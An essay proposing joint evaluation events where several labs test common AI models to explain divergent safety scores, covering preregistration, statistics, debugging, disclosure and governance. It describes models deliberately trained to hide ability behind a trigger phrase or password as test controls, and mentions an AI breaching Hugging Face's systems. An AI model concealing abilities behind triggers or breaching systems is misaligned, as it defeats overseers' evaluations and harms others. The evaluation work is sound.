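| Is the model safe to release? | Not reach it | The answer also depends on safeguards, users and monitoring |

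## A protocol for a joint evaluation event

The protocol below is a new proposal for finding out why labs report different scores. Many of its parts come from AI research, laboratory testing or the network engineers' bake-offs, and the table gives the origin of each step.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the claim | The organiser picks a safety claim and an evaluation that supports it | Standard advice to evaluators |
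| 2. Freeze the specification | The organiser fixes the tasks, limits and scoring rules | Preregistered AI studies |
| 3. Pick common models | Every lab tests the same three kinds of model | Controls in model comparisons; the combination is new |
| 4. Register settings | Each lab lodges its settings with the organiser | Preregistration; keeping the files sealed is new |
| 5. Run independently | Labs don't discuss results until all have reported | US rules for clinical laboratories |
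| 6. Exchange logs | Labs share transcripts and item-by-item scores | The institutes' 2024 pilot |
| 7. Diagnose | Labs swap one component at a time | Joint tests that varied one setting; the procedure is new |
| 8. Correct | Labs fix errors and the organiser clarifies the text | Bake-offs |
| 9. Rerun | Labs repeat the test, partly on unseen items | The 2024 pilot; the unseen items are new |
| 10. Publish both rounds | Readers see scores before and after correction | The 2024 pilot, for one benchmark; new as a rule |

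### Settling the rules before anyone runs the test

Of the five laboratories that tested one model on 400 prompts, A to D found 11 to 14% unsafe responses and E found 27%. If the developer claims that its model responds unsafely to fewer than 20% of such prompts, the gap matters because E's result contradicts the claim and the others support it. If E had reported 16%, all five results would have supported the claim. The organiser should therefore decide in advance how large a gap needs explaining, which in this example is 5 points.

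The specification has to cover awkward cases, such as refusals, crashed runs, answers that hit the length limit and successes that involve cheating. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict way to freeze a specification. Before collecting any data, the researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in one file. They would leave that file unedited even if they later found a flaw. An event can follow the same rule by issuing a corrected specification as version 1.1, so that readers know which version each score is based on.

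Each lab then registers its own settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for recording how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, which models they used while developing it, the judge model's version and prompt, and the plan for handling refusals and disagreements between judges. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know, because the lab may have kept the prompt that gave the result it expected. The organiser should keep these files sealed until every lab has reported. Otherwise a lab could copy a competitor's settings, and the two would agree without having interpreted the specification independently.

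In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers committed on 25 March 2026 to their datasets, 11 configurations, and rules for reading and excluding answers, then tested six models released afterwards. An organiser who runs regular events could likewise freeze the specification before the next model exists, so that nobody could choose settings that favour it.

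### Three kinds of common model

If the model is open-weight, each lab runs its own copy, so the comparison covers the serving software as well as the harness and scorer. The organiser publishes a checksum of the weights so every lab can confirm it has the same file.

All the labs test **a fixed version of a hosted model** through one company's service, so differences in how they host models can't affect the comparison. If their results agree on this model but not on the open-weight one, the likely cause is the way one of them serves the open-weight model. The company might change the hosted model partway through the event. The physics study guarded against this by checking the model identifier after every call and stopping if it didn't match. A company can also change its serving software without changing the identifier, so one lab should repeat a small set of prompts every day to detect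 such changes.

An organiser can alter a model so that its true rate of unsafe responses is known. For example, the organiser could train an open-weight model to reveal a dummy password on 80 of 400 prompts and refuse the rest, a rate of 20%. If all five labs reported 12%, the organiser would know they were wrong even though they agreed. Training rarely produces behaviour this exact, so the organiser would have to measure the altered model over many runs and have people read the responses. A simpler substitute is a program that stands in for the model and returns prewritten answers. It would test parsers and scorers exactly, but it couldn't test elicitation.

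To test elicitation, the organiser could train a capable model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Comparing each lab's score with the original model's would show how much of the hidden ability that lab recovered.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses similar controls when comparing models. Its null test compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference is a false alarm. Its positive controls are comparisons where a difference is known to exist. At an event, the duplicate model suggested earlier, entered under a second code name, would provide the null test, and the altered model would serve as the positive control. A lab that sees a difference between the duplicates, or misses the planted behaviour, has a problem with its method.

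### The fixed-settings and free-elicitation tracks

In the fixed-settings track, every lab uses the prompt, tools, token limit and number of attempts in the specification. At least some labs write their own harness and scorer, because comparing scores can't reveal a bug that every lab shares. The labs' scores should then differ only by chance. A gap larger than chance would explain means somebody's code is wrong or the specification is incomplete.

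In the free-elicitation track, the labs use the same model, tasks and scoring rules but choose their own prompts, harness and tools. This follows the rule of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that only scoring must always be comparable. Running both tracks on the same tasks, which is a new suggestion, would let an organiser separate three things that a single published score combines.

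Suppose five labs score between 39% and 42% on a set of hacking tasks under fixed settings. The scores nearly match, so the labs are running the same test. With the same budget of 2.5 million tokens but a free choice of harness, the best lab reaches 50%, so its skill with the harness added 8 to 11 points. Raising the budget to 25 million tokens adds another 13 points, bringing the score to 63%.

The highest of several scores is partly luck. If five equally skilled labs test the same model and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The organiser should therefore run the winning setup again on new tasks before publishing its score as the model's best performance.

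Labs in the free-elicitation track also need tasks to practise on. The organiser should split the tasks into a tuning set and a final set, using the same split for everyone so that every lab reports on the same tasks. The organiser should withhold the final set until labs have finished tuning and registered their settings.

### How many items an event needs

An event that is too small will miss real gaps. The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level, which means the test should detect a real gap of the chosen size 80% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap. These targets correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve.

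If each lab draws its own items, the number that each lab needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate of unsafe responses and d is the gap to detect. For a rate near 30% and a gap of 5 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,320 items per lab.

If the labs share the same items, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / d²

where c is the share of items on which the two labs' verdicts conflict. If they conflict on 10% of items, the labs need 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 310 shared items. This is a slight approximation, because the exact formula subtracts d² from c.

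Sharing items helps because some prompts are harder than others. When the labs draw separate prompts, one lab may get a harder set by chance, and its score will differ even if both use the same method. With shared prompts, both labs face the same difficulty, and every item on which they agree cancels out of the comparison. If the labs' verdicts were unrelated, they would conflict on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of items. The second formula would then give 1,320 again, so the whole saving comes from reducing conflicts from 42% to 10%.

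On 310 shared items with a 5-point gap, the labs would disagree on about 31. E might call 23 of those unsafe where A called them safe, and the reverse might happen on the other 8. A split that uneven is unlikely to be chance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a real case in which two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 items and split almost evenly, 18 one way and 17 the other. With that many disagreements, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more.

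| Items in conflict | Shared items for a 5-point gap | Shared items for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 80 |
| 22.5% | 710 | 180 |
| 42% (unrelated verdicts) | 1,320 | 330 |

Real savings are often smaller than the fourfold saving in this example. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of different models from a public leaderboard and found that testing both models on the same items reduced the number of items required by a median factor of 2.15. Two labs testing the same model should get conflicting results on an item less often than two different models would, provided that the model answers consistently.

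Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a calculator for separate items and reducing it according to how strongly the two sets of results correlate. With three of the five tools he checked, this gives about half the correct number. In his example, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

The calculation covers one pair of labs, but five labs make ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce false alarms too often. Dividing the 5% by ten fixes this but raises the number of shared items needed from about 310 to about 530.

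To claim that two labs agree, the organiser needs an equivalence test with limits fixed in advance, as in *A Calibrated Instrument*. Failing to find a gap isn't enough, since a small event would miss most gaps. With 310 shared items and conflicting results on 10% of them, the 90% confidence interval around the observed gap extends about 3 points each way. If the observed gap is 1 point, the interval runs from −2 to 4. This is within 5 points of zero, so the labs can say that they agree to within 5 points.

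Safety evaluations often have too few items to support such claims, especially once an analyst divides the items by topic. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, increased its set of paired refusal questions from 30 to 50 because the smaller set could detect only flagrant bias. Its software labels any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and doesn't test it. An event could adopt this rule so that nobody publicizes a result based on six prompts about one kind of weapon.

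Related test items also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors on a reading test roughly tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. ExploitBench's flags are also related, because an attempt that fails at an early stage usually misses the later flags too. An organiser who treated each flag as independent would greatly overestimate the precision of the result.

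### Repeated runs and agent tasks

The 10% conflict rate is reasonable for two scorers marking the same transcripts, or for a model that answers consistently, but agents are less consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. With an unchanged setup, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

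Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't remove the variation. On one task, two runs produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, this implies that two runs of the same agent would give different results on about 22.5% of tasks, even if two labs had identical code. The second row of the table therefore applies, and the labs would need about 710 shared tasks to detect a 5-point gap from single runs, while Cybench has 40.

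Repeated attempts can make up for the shortage, depending on what the labs want to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from a model's varying answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only the noise in the answers. Miller's formula for the required number of items shows this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / d²

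Here K is the number of attempts per item, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two sets of answers, and ω² measures how much the true gap varies across items. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts would help less and less, because they don't reduce ω².

Two labs in the fixed-settings track only need to know whether they get the same result on these 40 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no noise and ω² drops out. More attempts at each task therefore keep improving precision. If the 40 tasks are about as unpredictable as Bjarnason and colleagues' 500, one run through them has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take 2 × 7.84 × 5.3² / 5², or about 18 attempts at each task per lab, while a 10-point gap would take only five.

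The institutes' 2025 exercise on agents seems to support using fewer attempts. In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI and its partners found that uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after five attempts per task. This is probably because they were estimating a general success rate from a limited set of tasks, and more attempts can't make 40 tasks represent all of hacking. An event could reasonably use 18 attempts to compare labs without drawing a precise conclusion about the model's hacking ability.

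The organiser should run a small pilot to measure how much the model's results vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. At a 30% success rate, a correlation of 0.76 corresponds to the 10% conflict rate. Published error bars may be too narrow to rely on, since *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

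### Swapping components to find the cause

Suppose the five laboratories exchange logs after the first round and confirm that E's 27% is far outside the range that chance would explain. E's transcripts are longer than the others', and E uses its own scorer. Either difference could explain the result.

The labs should begin with the scorer, because they can test it without running the model again. They apply the common scorer to E's stored transcripts and get 26%, so the scorer accounts for 1 of the 14 points between E's original result and the 13% median. Next, E runs the model again with the common token limit, and the result under the common scorer is 13%. Finally, E applies its own scorer to the new transcripts and gets 14%.

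| | Lab E's scorer | Common scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Lab E's token limit | 27% | 26% |
| Common token limit | 14% | 13% |

The token limit explains the gap, and the scorer has little effect. The fourth figure is useful because components can interact. If it had been 25% instead of 14%, E's scorer would probably have been counting cut-off answers as unsafe, a fault that testing the scorer only on E's long answers would have missed. E should also repeat the test once with its original limit, in case the model's host changed something between the two rounds.

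When the engineers read the code, they find that E's harness did not apply the specification's 300-token limit. This was E's error, but the transcripts also show that the model often begins with a warning and gives the harmful details later, after the point where the other four labs cut it off. The limit hid about half of the unsafe responses. Without it, 26% of responses are unsafe, so the developer's claim of fewer than 20% does not hold for any user who lets the model finish. E should fix its code, and the organiser should change the specification.

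A stored log can sometimes replace a rerun. Laboratory E could have cut its saved answers at 300 tokens and scored what was left, as long as the model hadn't been told its limit. UK AISI and its partners did something similar with agents, using logs from long runs to estimate success rates at smaller budgets and counting a success only if the agent had finished within the smaller budget. Logs can't show what a model would have written under a longer limit, so laboratories A to D would have to rerun the test with one. If their scores then rose to about 26%, that would also confirm the explanation.

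A real harness has many more settings, and trying every combination of ten settings would take 1,024 runs. If a single setting is responsible, engineers can find it faster by replacing half of the remaining possible settings at a time. With 16 possibilities, this takes four runs. The labs can do this only if their code has interchangeable parts, which is one reason to follow the International Network's advice to build evaluations from separate modules.

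### When a model does the judging

Many safety evaluations need a judge model, so the specification should fix its version and prompt. Even then, the common judge shouldn't count as correct by definition. Im found that the direction of a judge's errors could reverse with a stronger judge model and a different prompt. The labs therefore need a sample of transcripts with human labels, which lets them estimate how often each judge is wrong and correct for it:

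true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose one lab's judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, while another lab's judge catches 95% but wrongly flags 15%. If the first lab reports that 13% of responses were unsafe and the second reports 25%, the formula gives 12.5% for both, so the difference between their reports comes from the judges.

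The correction is only as accurate as the human labels. If people disagree about what counts as unsafe, the organiser should publish the range of corrected rates. The sample also has to come from the model under test, because a judge may make different mistakes with another model's writing.

### Dangerous transcripts

Organizers can avoid much of the risk of sharing dangerous logs by starting with harmless material. A test in which a model searches for a dummy password uses the same parser, token limit and retry rules as one in which it attacks a browser, so many coding errors will appear in both.

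When the labs need dangerous tasks, they can share the results at two levels of detail. Every participant would see a table with each item's code number, verdict, token count and error messages. Only a few vetted engineers from the two labs that disagree would read the full transcripts, on a computer that belongs to one of those labs. Lab A can also send its scoring program to lab E, which runs it on its own transcripts and returns only the verdicts. If the scorer relies on a judge model, that model has to run on E's computers too, or E would have to send the transcripts elsewhere for scoring.

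A company that hosts a model receives every task the model is given. It could learn the contents of a private test, and the tasks could end up in training data. The most sensitive items are therefore better suited to open-weight models run on the labs' own machines.

### Correction and the second round

The event needs rules for corrections, because a lab with an unusual score will feel pressure to move towards the others. A lab should change its code only after somebody has identified a specific error, not because it dislikes its score. If the specification didn't cover the point at issue, the organiser should amend it and every lab should run the test again.

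Some items in the second round should be new, because the labs have seen and discussed the first set. At least one lab that made no changes should also rerun the test. If its score changes, the new items or the model's host may explain part of the other labs' improvement.

Publishing only the corrected scores from the second round would mislead readers. The first round shows how much labs' scores differ when they work alone, as they do when they write system cards, and the second shows how much of that difference they can remove. If five labs' scores differ by 16 points in the first round and 3 in the second, a reader should trust the second set and be wary of comparing the scores labs ordinarily publish.

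### What it would cost

If five labs each made 18 attempts at each of 40 tasks, they would make 3,600 attempts per model in the first round. Attempts at AISI's highest token limit cost about $10 each on average, so the first round would cost about $36,000 per model. Two full rounds with three models would cost about $216,000, not counting engineers' time, which could easily cost more.

An organiser who wants to catch only 10-point gaps needs five attempts per task, or 1,000 in all. The first round then costs about $10,000 per model. Labs can save more by starting with a few tasks to catch broken harnesses before the full run. The cheapest useful event would have every lab score one shared set of transcripts, without running the models themselves.

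### Preregistration, shared logs and agreed methods

Existing proposals cover parts of this protocol, and each would help even without an event. Preregistration stops a lab from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the results, but it can't catch a bug. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses and scoring rubrics and included a published log of later changes, among them a switch to a different main statistical method. Its code still contained a pattern-matching error that created a false 48-point gap on one test. The researchers found the error by reading the model's responses next to the scores.

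Shared log formats let organisations read one another's evaluation logs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for evaluation results, with optional records of each prompt, answer and score. Its software converts logs from three popular frameworks, including Inspect. Its public repository keeps old results when new ones are added, so it includes two conflicting scores for the same model on a well-known knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, and records the different harness used for each.

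Batzner and colleagues also compared runs item by item. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from the HELM project and checked the new scores against the official ones. On one benchmark, the two sets of runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced text. The logs showed both problems, but Batzner and colleagues caution that a reader can't always identify the cause from a log when details of the serving software are missing. At an event, participants can ask the engineer who ran the test, or run it again.

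An event needs records of both the plan and the run, because an engineer can recognise an error only by comparing them. *Every Eval Ever* records what happened in a run. By design, *Evaluation Cards* leaves the decisions researchers made before a run to preregistration systems, because published results seldom contain them.

Labs could also agree on one method for each public benchmark, and they should do so wherever they want to compare models. This would remove many deliberate differences with little effort. It wouldn't remove coding errors, such as the parsing fault behind Singapore's first score in the 2024 pilot, or settle choices that the agreed text omits. The fixed-settings track would test whether labs that have agreed on a method can follow it.

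## Who would run the events, and on what terms

The protocol assumes that companies will attend, hand over their logs and fix whatever the event finds. Makers of network equipment did this because they would otherwise have lost sales, since customers return phones that can't connect to other phones. An AI lab whose safety score is wrong may not notice any consequence, so premise 5 is the weakest part of the case for these events.

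### What a wrong score costs a lab

If a fault in a safety test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the lab may delay a release or pay for safeguards it doesn't need, so its engineers have a good reason to find the fault. A fault that makes the model look safer than it is doesn't delay the release, and people outside the company bear most of the risk.

Honest staff can end up with biased scores this way. Suppose a lab's evaluations contain 20 faults, ten that make the model look more dangerous than it is and ten that make it look safer. Engineers look hard at alarming results and find eight of the ten faults behind them, but they check reassuring results less closely and find only two of those ten. Of the ten faults that remain, eight make the model look safer than it is.

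Labs don't always want low scores, because a high score on a hacking evaluation can help sell a model to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. Labs have no such marketing incentive for evaluations of whether a model can help amateurs make a pathogen.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the economic argument that companies engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Someone else then has to make it worthwhile for these companies to pay for accuracy.

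### Buyers, insurers, auditors and courts

Ordinary business customers are unlikely to press labs to take part. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it gives correct answers about mortgages, and a wrong score on ExploitBench doesn't affect that. Governments are more likely to apply pressure because they buy AI and also have to deal with its misuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend making audits a condition of public procurement, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence. A government could also require sellers to have taken part in a joint evaluation event within the past year.

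Insurers care about accuracy, but only up to the policy limit. Suppose a scoring error hides a fault in a lab's safeguards that raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%. Society's expected loss rises by $10 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million expects to lose only $500,000 more a year, so it would charge the lab for a twentieth of the added risk. Insurance may therefore work better for frequent, moderate losses than for the catastrophes that many safety claims concern. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude from ordinary policies.

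Auditors have a reputation to protect, but they also need clients. Suppose three auditing firms would score the same model at 30%, 40% and 50% on a hacking evaluation, and the lab's policy requires stronger safeguards at 45%. A lab that chooses its own auditor can pick one of the two that would score the model below the threshold. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that without rules, careless firms will undercut careful ones. Comparing the three firms on a common model would at least show customers that their scores mean different things.

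Lawsuits can make an error expensive. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Connecticut instead rewards companies whose AI systems pass an independent check. Under a pilot programme the state created in May 2026, these companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

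But liability can also keep labs away. The logs that explain a wrong score would help a claimant's lawyers, so a lab's own lawyers may prefer that nobody create them. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", legal protections for good-faith auditors who follow established practice. For an event, a sensible version would protect a lab that finds an error only if it corrects the error promptly and stops quoting the old score.

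So premise 5 is only partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals will test each other's released models and publish unflattering results. Nobody has shown that a lab will correct an error when the correction would delay a product, and most labs would probably do so only if a buyer, a regulator or a contract required it.

### MLPerf, where competitors check each other

AI companies already take part in a joint test with commercial stakes. MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google enter it. The organiser is MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include many of the competitors.

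Entrants choose between two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model on the same data. In its speed tests for running models, a system must also reach a fixed accuracy, often 99% of the reference model's. Otherwise a company could gain speed by letting the answers get worse. The open division lets entrants change the model or the method. These divisions closely resemble the protocol's fixed-settings and free-elicitation tracks.

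Companies entering MLPerf submit their results, logs and code by a common deadline. They can then examine one another's submissions and file objections. A committee that includes the entrants resolves these objections before all the results are published on the same day. Automatic tests check for shortcuts, for example by repeating a query to see whether the system has stored the answer. The rules also provide for audits of a few submissions. Companies may publish MLPerf figures without this review, but they have to label them as unverified.

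The review works because the participants are rivals. Nvidia's and AMD's engineers have an obvious reason to look for illegitimate shortcuts in each other's code. Safety evaluations could work the same way, since a lab may not want to find a fault that makes its own model look safe, but its competitors would. However, a handful of companies that expect to meet again next year might quietly agree to go easy on one another, so an organiser should also have outsiders examine some submissions chosen at random.

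Two features of MLPerf wouldn't suit a safety comparison. First, a company can decline to enter or withdraw a result before publication. This does little harm in a speed test, because buyers can draw their own conclusions from a missing number, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety comparison. If five labs test a model and the one with a very different score withdraws, the public sees only the four matching scores, which overstate how well the labs agree. Second, MLPerf publishes entrants' code, but the harness for a hacking evaluation may contain working attack methods.

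The incentives differ too. Buyers use MLPerf results to choose hardware, so a good result brings in money. MLPerf is good evidence that competitors will accept common rules and mutual inspection, but much weaker evidence that they would accept them for a safety test, where the best outcome is that nothing goes wrong.

### Who could convene an event

An organiser needs independence, technical skill, access to models and the freedom to publish bad news. No existing type of organisation has all four.

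| Convener | Independence from labs | Expertise | Access to models | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Low | High | High for members' models | Whatever members accept |
| Government institutes | High, though politics can interfere | High in a few countries | Good where labs have agreed to it | Good, within secrecy rules |
| Standards body | Fairly high | High on procedure | Little | Publishes standards, seldom company results |
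| Non-profit | Depends on its funders | Varies | Whatever labs grant | Good if the entry contract secures it |
| Licensed verifier | Low if labs pay it directly | High | Good at its own clients | Depends on contract and law |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It could organise an event faster than anyone else, because its members own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. But its members would also decide what outsiders learn, so the Forum would suit a private rehearsal better than an event meant to support public claims.

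Government institutes have already run joint tests, and they can vet staff and handle dangerous material. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 allowing the federal government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release if developers agree. But government bodies depend on politics. The US took no part in the institutes' 2025 exercise on agents, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that changes of government, budget limits and salary caps can weaken a public body. A month would be too short for two rounds of testing and an appeal, so events should check evaluation methods on released models rather than add another requirement before each launch.

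A standards body is well suited to own the specification because it routinely corrects ambiguous text. But it would be a poor host for the debugging, which needs people who can run agents and read thousands of lines of logs.

A licensed verifier should take part in the events, since its own scores need checking, but it shouldn't run them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verifier can't credibly certify its own methods, and that whoever licenses verifiers should not conduct evaluations. An organiser that sells evaluations would be grading its competitors. The same objection applies to a non-profit such as METR, which also tests models.

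That leaves a non-profit that does no evaluations for clients, with a government institute as its partner. The non-profit would run the event and publish the results, and the institute would host the tasks that are too dangerous to circulate. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution in the US, shows that such a body can take industry money. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and separate committees review its projects independently of the funders. This is encouraging but not decisive, because HEI studies pollution in general, while the non-profit would publish individual companies' mistakes.

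### When to publish

If the events were confidential, like ETSI's Plugtests, customers and regulators would learn nothing about any particular lab. Publishing the results immediately would fix this, but labs would then send lawyers or not attend.

Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in software. Many give the maker 90 days to fix the flaw before they publish it. The rule below is a new proposal that applies the same idea to evaluation errors.

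| Time | What happens | Who learns the details |
|---|---|---|
| Before the runs | The organiser lists the participants, models and specification | Everyone |
| Day 0 | Labs submit first-round scores and lose the right to withdraw | The organiser |
| Days 1 to 60 | Labs exchange logs, find the causes of gaps and rerun | Participants, in confidence |
| Days 61 to 89 | A panel hears appeals | The panel and the labs concerned |
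| Day 90 | The organiser publishes both rounds by name, with causes and open disputes | Everyone |
| Within 7 days of discovery | The organiser reports any error that undermines a safety claim about a model in use | The relevant regulator or government institute |

Labs might fairly object that naming them punishes the ones that volunteer. The published report should therefore list errors found and fixed beside the final score, so that a lab with three corrected errors looks more diligent than one that never attended. Critics of the labs might object that a model with understated risks could stay on the market during the 90 days of confidentiality. The seven-day report is for that case. It would make some labs more reluctant to take part, but an organiser would find it hard to defend keeping such an error confidential for three months.

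### A lab that refuses to correct an error

Suppose five labs test a common model on 40 hacking tasks in the fixed-settings track. Four report scores between 48% and 52%. Lab C reports 35%, or 14 solved tasks. On day 20, engineers run the common scorer on lab C's transcripts and count 20 solved tasks, or 50%. Lab C's scorer gives credit only if the model submits the flag, while the specification gives credit for finding it.

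Lab C used the same scorer in the system card for its newest model, which scored 36%. The lab's policy requires stronger safeguards at 40%. The model is already in use and its correct score may be above that threshold, so the organiser has to inform the regulator by day 27. Lab C could check in an afternoon by scoring its stored transcripts again.

Lab C refuses. Its managers argue that an attacker who overlooks the flag hasn't succeeded. This is a reasonable view of what the evaluation should measure, and lab C can propose it for the next version of the specification, but it doesn't change what the current version requires. The appeal panel gives both scorers a set of runs with known outcomes, confirms that lab C's scorer departs from the specification, and rejects the appeal.

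On day 90 the organiser publishes 35% and 50% side by side, with the cause and lab C's reply. Lab C can't prevent this by withdrawing, and because it signed the publication rule when it entered, it can't rely on the confidentiality agreement either. Readers of lab C's system card now know that the 36% is probably too low.

After that, the organiser has no further powers. Lab C can leave its system card and safeguards unchanged and skip the next event. Only a government buyer, a regulator, or an auditor who refuses to sign can impose consequences. The rule replaces a hidden error with a public refusal to correct it, which helps only if one of them is paying attention.

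A lab could benefit by withholding its transcripts so that nobody can establish the cause. Kalkar and colleagues suggest handling a similar problem in audits by making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding. Under that approach, the organiser would publish lab C's 35% with a note that the lab had withheld the logs needed to explain it. Outsiders would then have little reason to rely on that score.

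The rule also has to protect a lab that is right when the others are wrong, as seven labs were about the innocent suspect in NIST's second DNA study, so the organiser shouldn't replace a disputed score with the majority's. If lab C had found a real fault in the specification, publishing both scores and lab C's explanation would be the quickest way to persuade everyone else.

### Money and appeals

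Labs could each pay the organiser directly, but an organiser that depends on a few large customers may hesitate to embarrass them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that companies pay into a common fund without choosing their evaluator or influencing the result. Their examples are the mandatory fees that public companies pay to the US body overseeing company auditors, and the fees that drug makers pay for government review of new medicines. Both arrangements depend on legislation. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through a trust that began with $130 million, but it still relies on Meta to add money.

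An event is cheap enough that labs could start one without a law requiring it. Suppose an event with ten labs costs $1 million, including staff and secure computers. Five large labs could pay $180,000 each and five small ones $20,000 each. Even the larger fee is small for a company that spends billions on computing. A government grant could cover part of the cost, so that the largest labs couldn't end the event by refusing to pay. Taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising tests of private products, though they also benefit if the tests are accurate.

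Appeals need people who understand the code and don't work for a competitor, and there aren't many. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and lab employees often share social networks and ideas about AI risk. They propose that a panel of qualified verifiers who had no part in the original evaluation should hear technical disputes, and that a separate arbitrator should make binding decisions about access to information. For an evaluation event, the panel's task can be quite narrow. A test can often show whether a scorer marks a recorded run correctly, so the panel needs judgement mainly where the specification is unclear. In those cases it should say so and send the text back for correction, without declaring either lab at fault.

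### Competition law

Competitors who meet to discuss technical standards can break competition law even if the stated subject is safety. A well-known American case involved a safety code for boilers, written by a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor sat on the committee. He and colleagues arranged for someone to send the society a question about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman, who had helped plan the question, wrote the reply. The competitor's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

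An evaluation event could go wrong in much the same way if engineers from three large labs interpreted an unclear scoring rule so that a smaller competitor's model appeared dangerous. The remedy is to have people without a stake in the result interpret the rules, publish their reasons and let any affected company appeal.

Organisers should also keep prices, release dates and training plans out of the discussions, and have a competition lawyer attend. Participants can agree on how to calculate a score, but an agreement not to release models above a certain score is far riskier legally, because it limits what competitors may sell. Some people would welcome such an agreement on safety grounds, but it would need a government's explicit approval, and participants can check safety claims without agreeing to limit releases.

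US law already reduces the antitrust risk of ordinary technical cooperation. Standards bodies that notify the government of their work can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages normally allowed in competition cases. This protection doesn't automatically extend to every participating company, so the labs' lawyers will still be cautious.

### Trade secrets, access and small labs

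A lab's harness can be valuable. If its prompts and tools raise a model's score from 42% to 50%, competitors would want to copy them. This matters little in the fixed-settings track. In the free-elicitation track, a lab could show its harness only to the organiser's staff and publish a description, with details such as the token budget and whether the model could search the web. Other labs then couldn't learn from the best method, which would be a real loss for safety. Publishing the full harness after six months might be an acceptable compromise, except for methods that would help attackers.

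Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having AI systems summarise what is too sensitive to share. The on-site arrangement suits an evaluation event. Summaries are riskier, because the faults that explain a gap are often tiny. A summary of the Kimi K2 transcripts might easily have failed to mention that the marker was missing.

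In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. This would solve much of the access problem within one lab, but it wouldn't reveal differences between labs if each evaluator sees only one company's code and signs an agreement not to discuss it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, disputes about publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. A small addition to these contracts would help a great deal by letting evaluators share logs and item-by-item scores with embedded evaluators at other labs to explain a difference.

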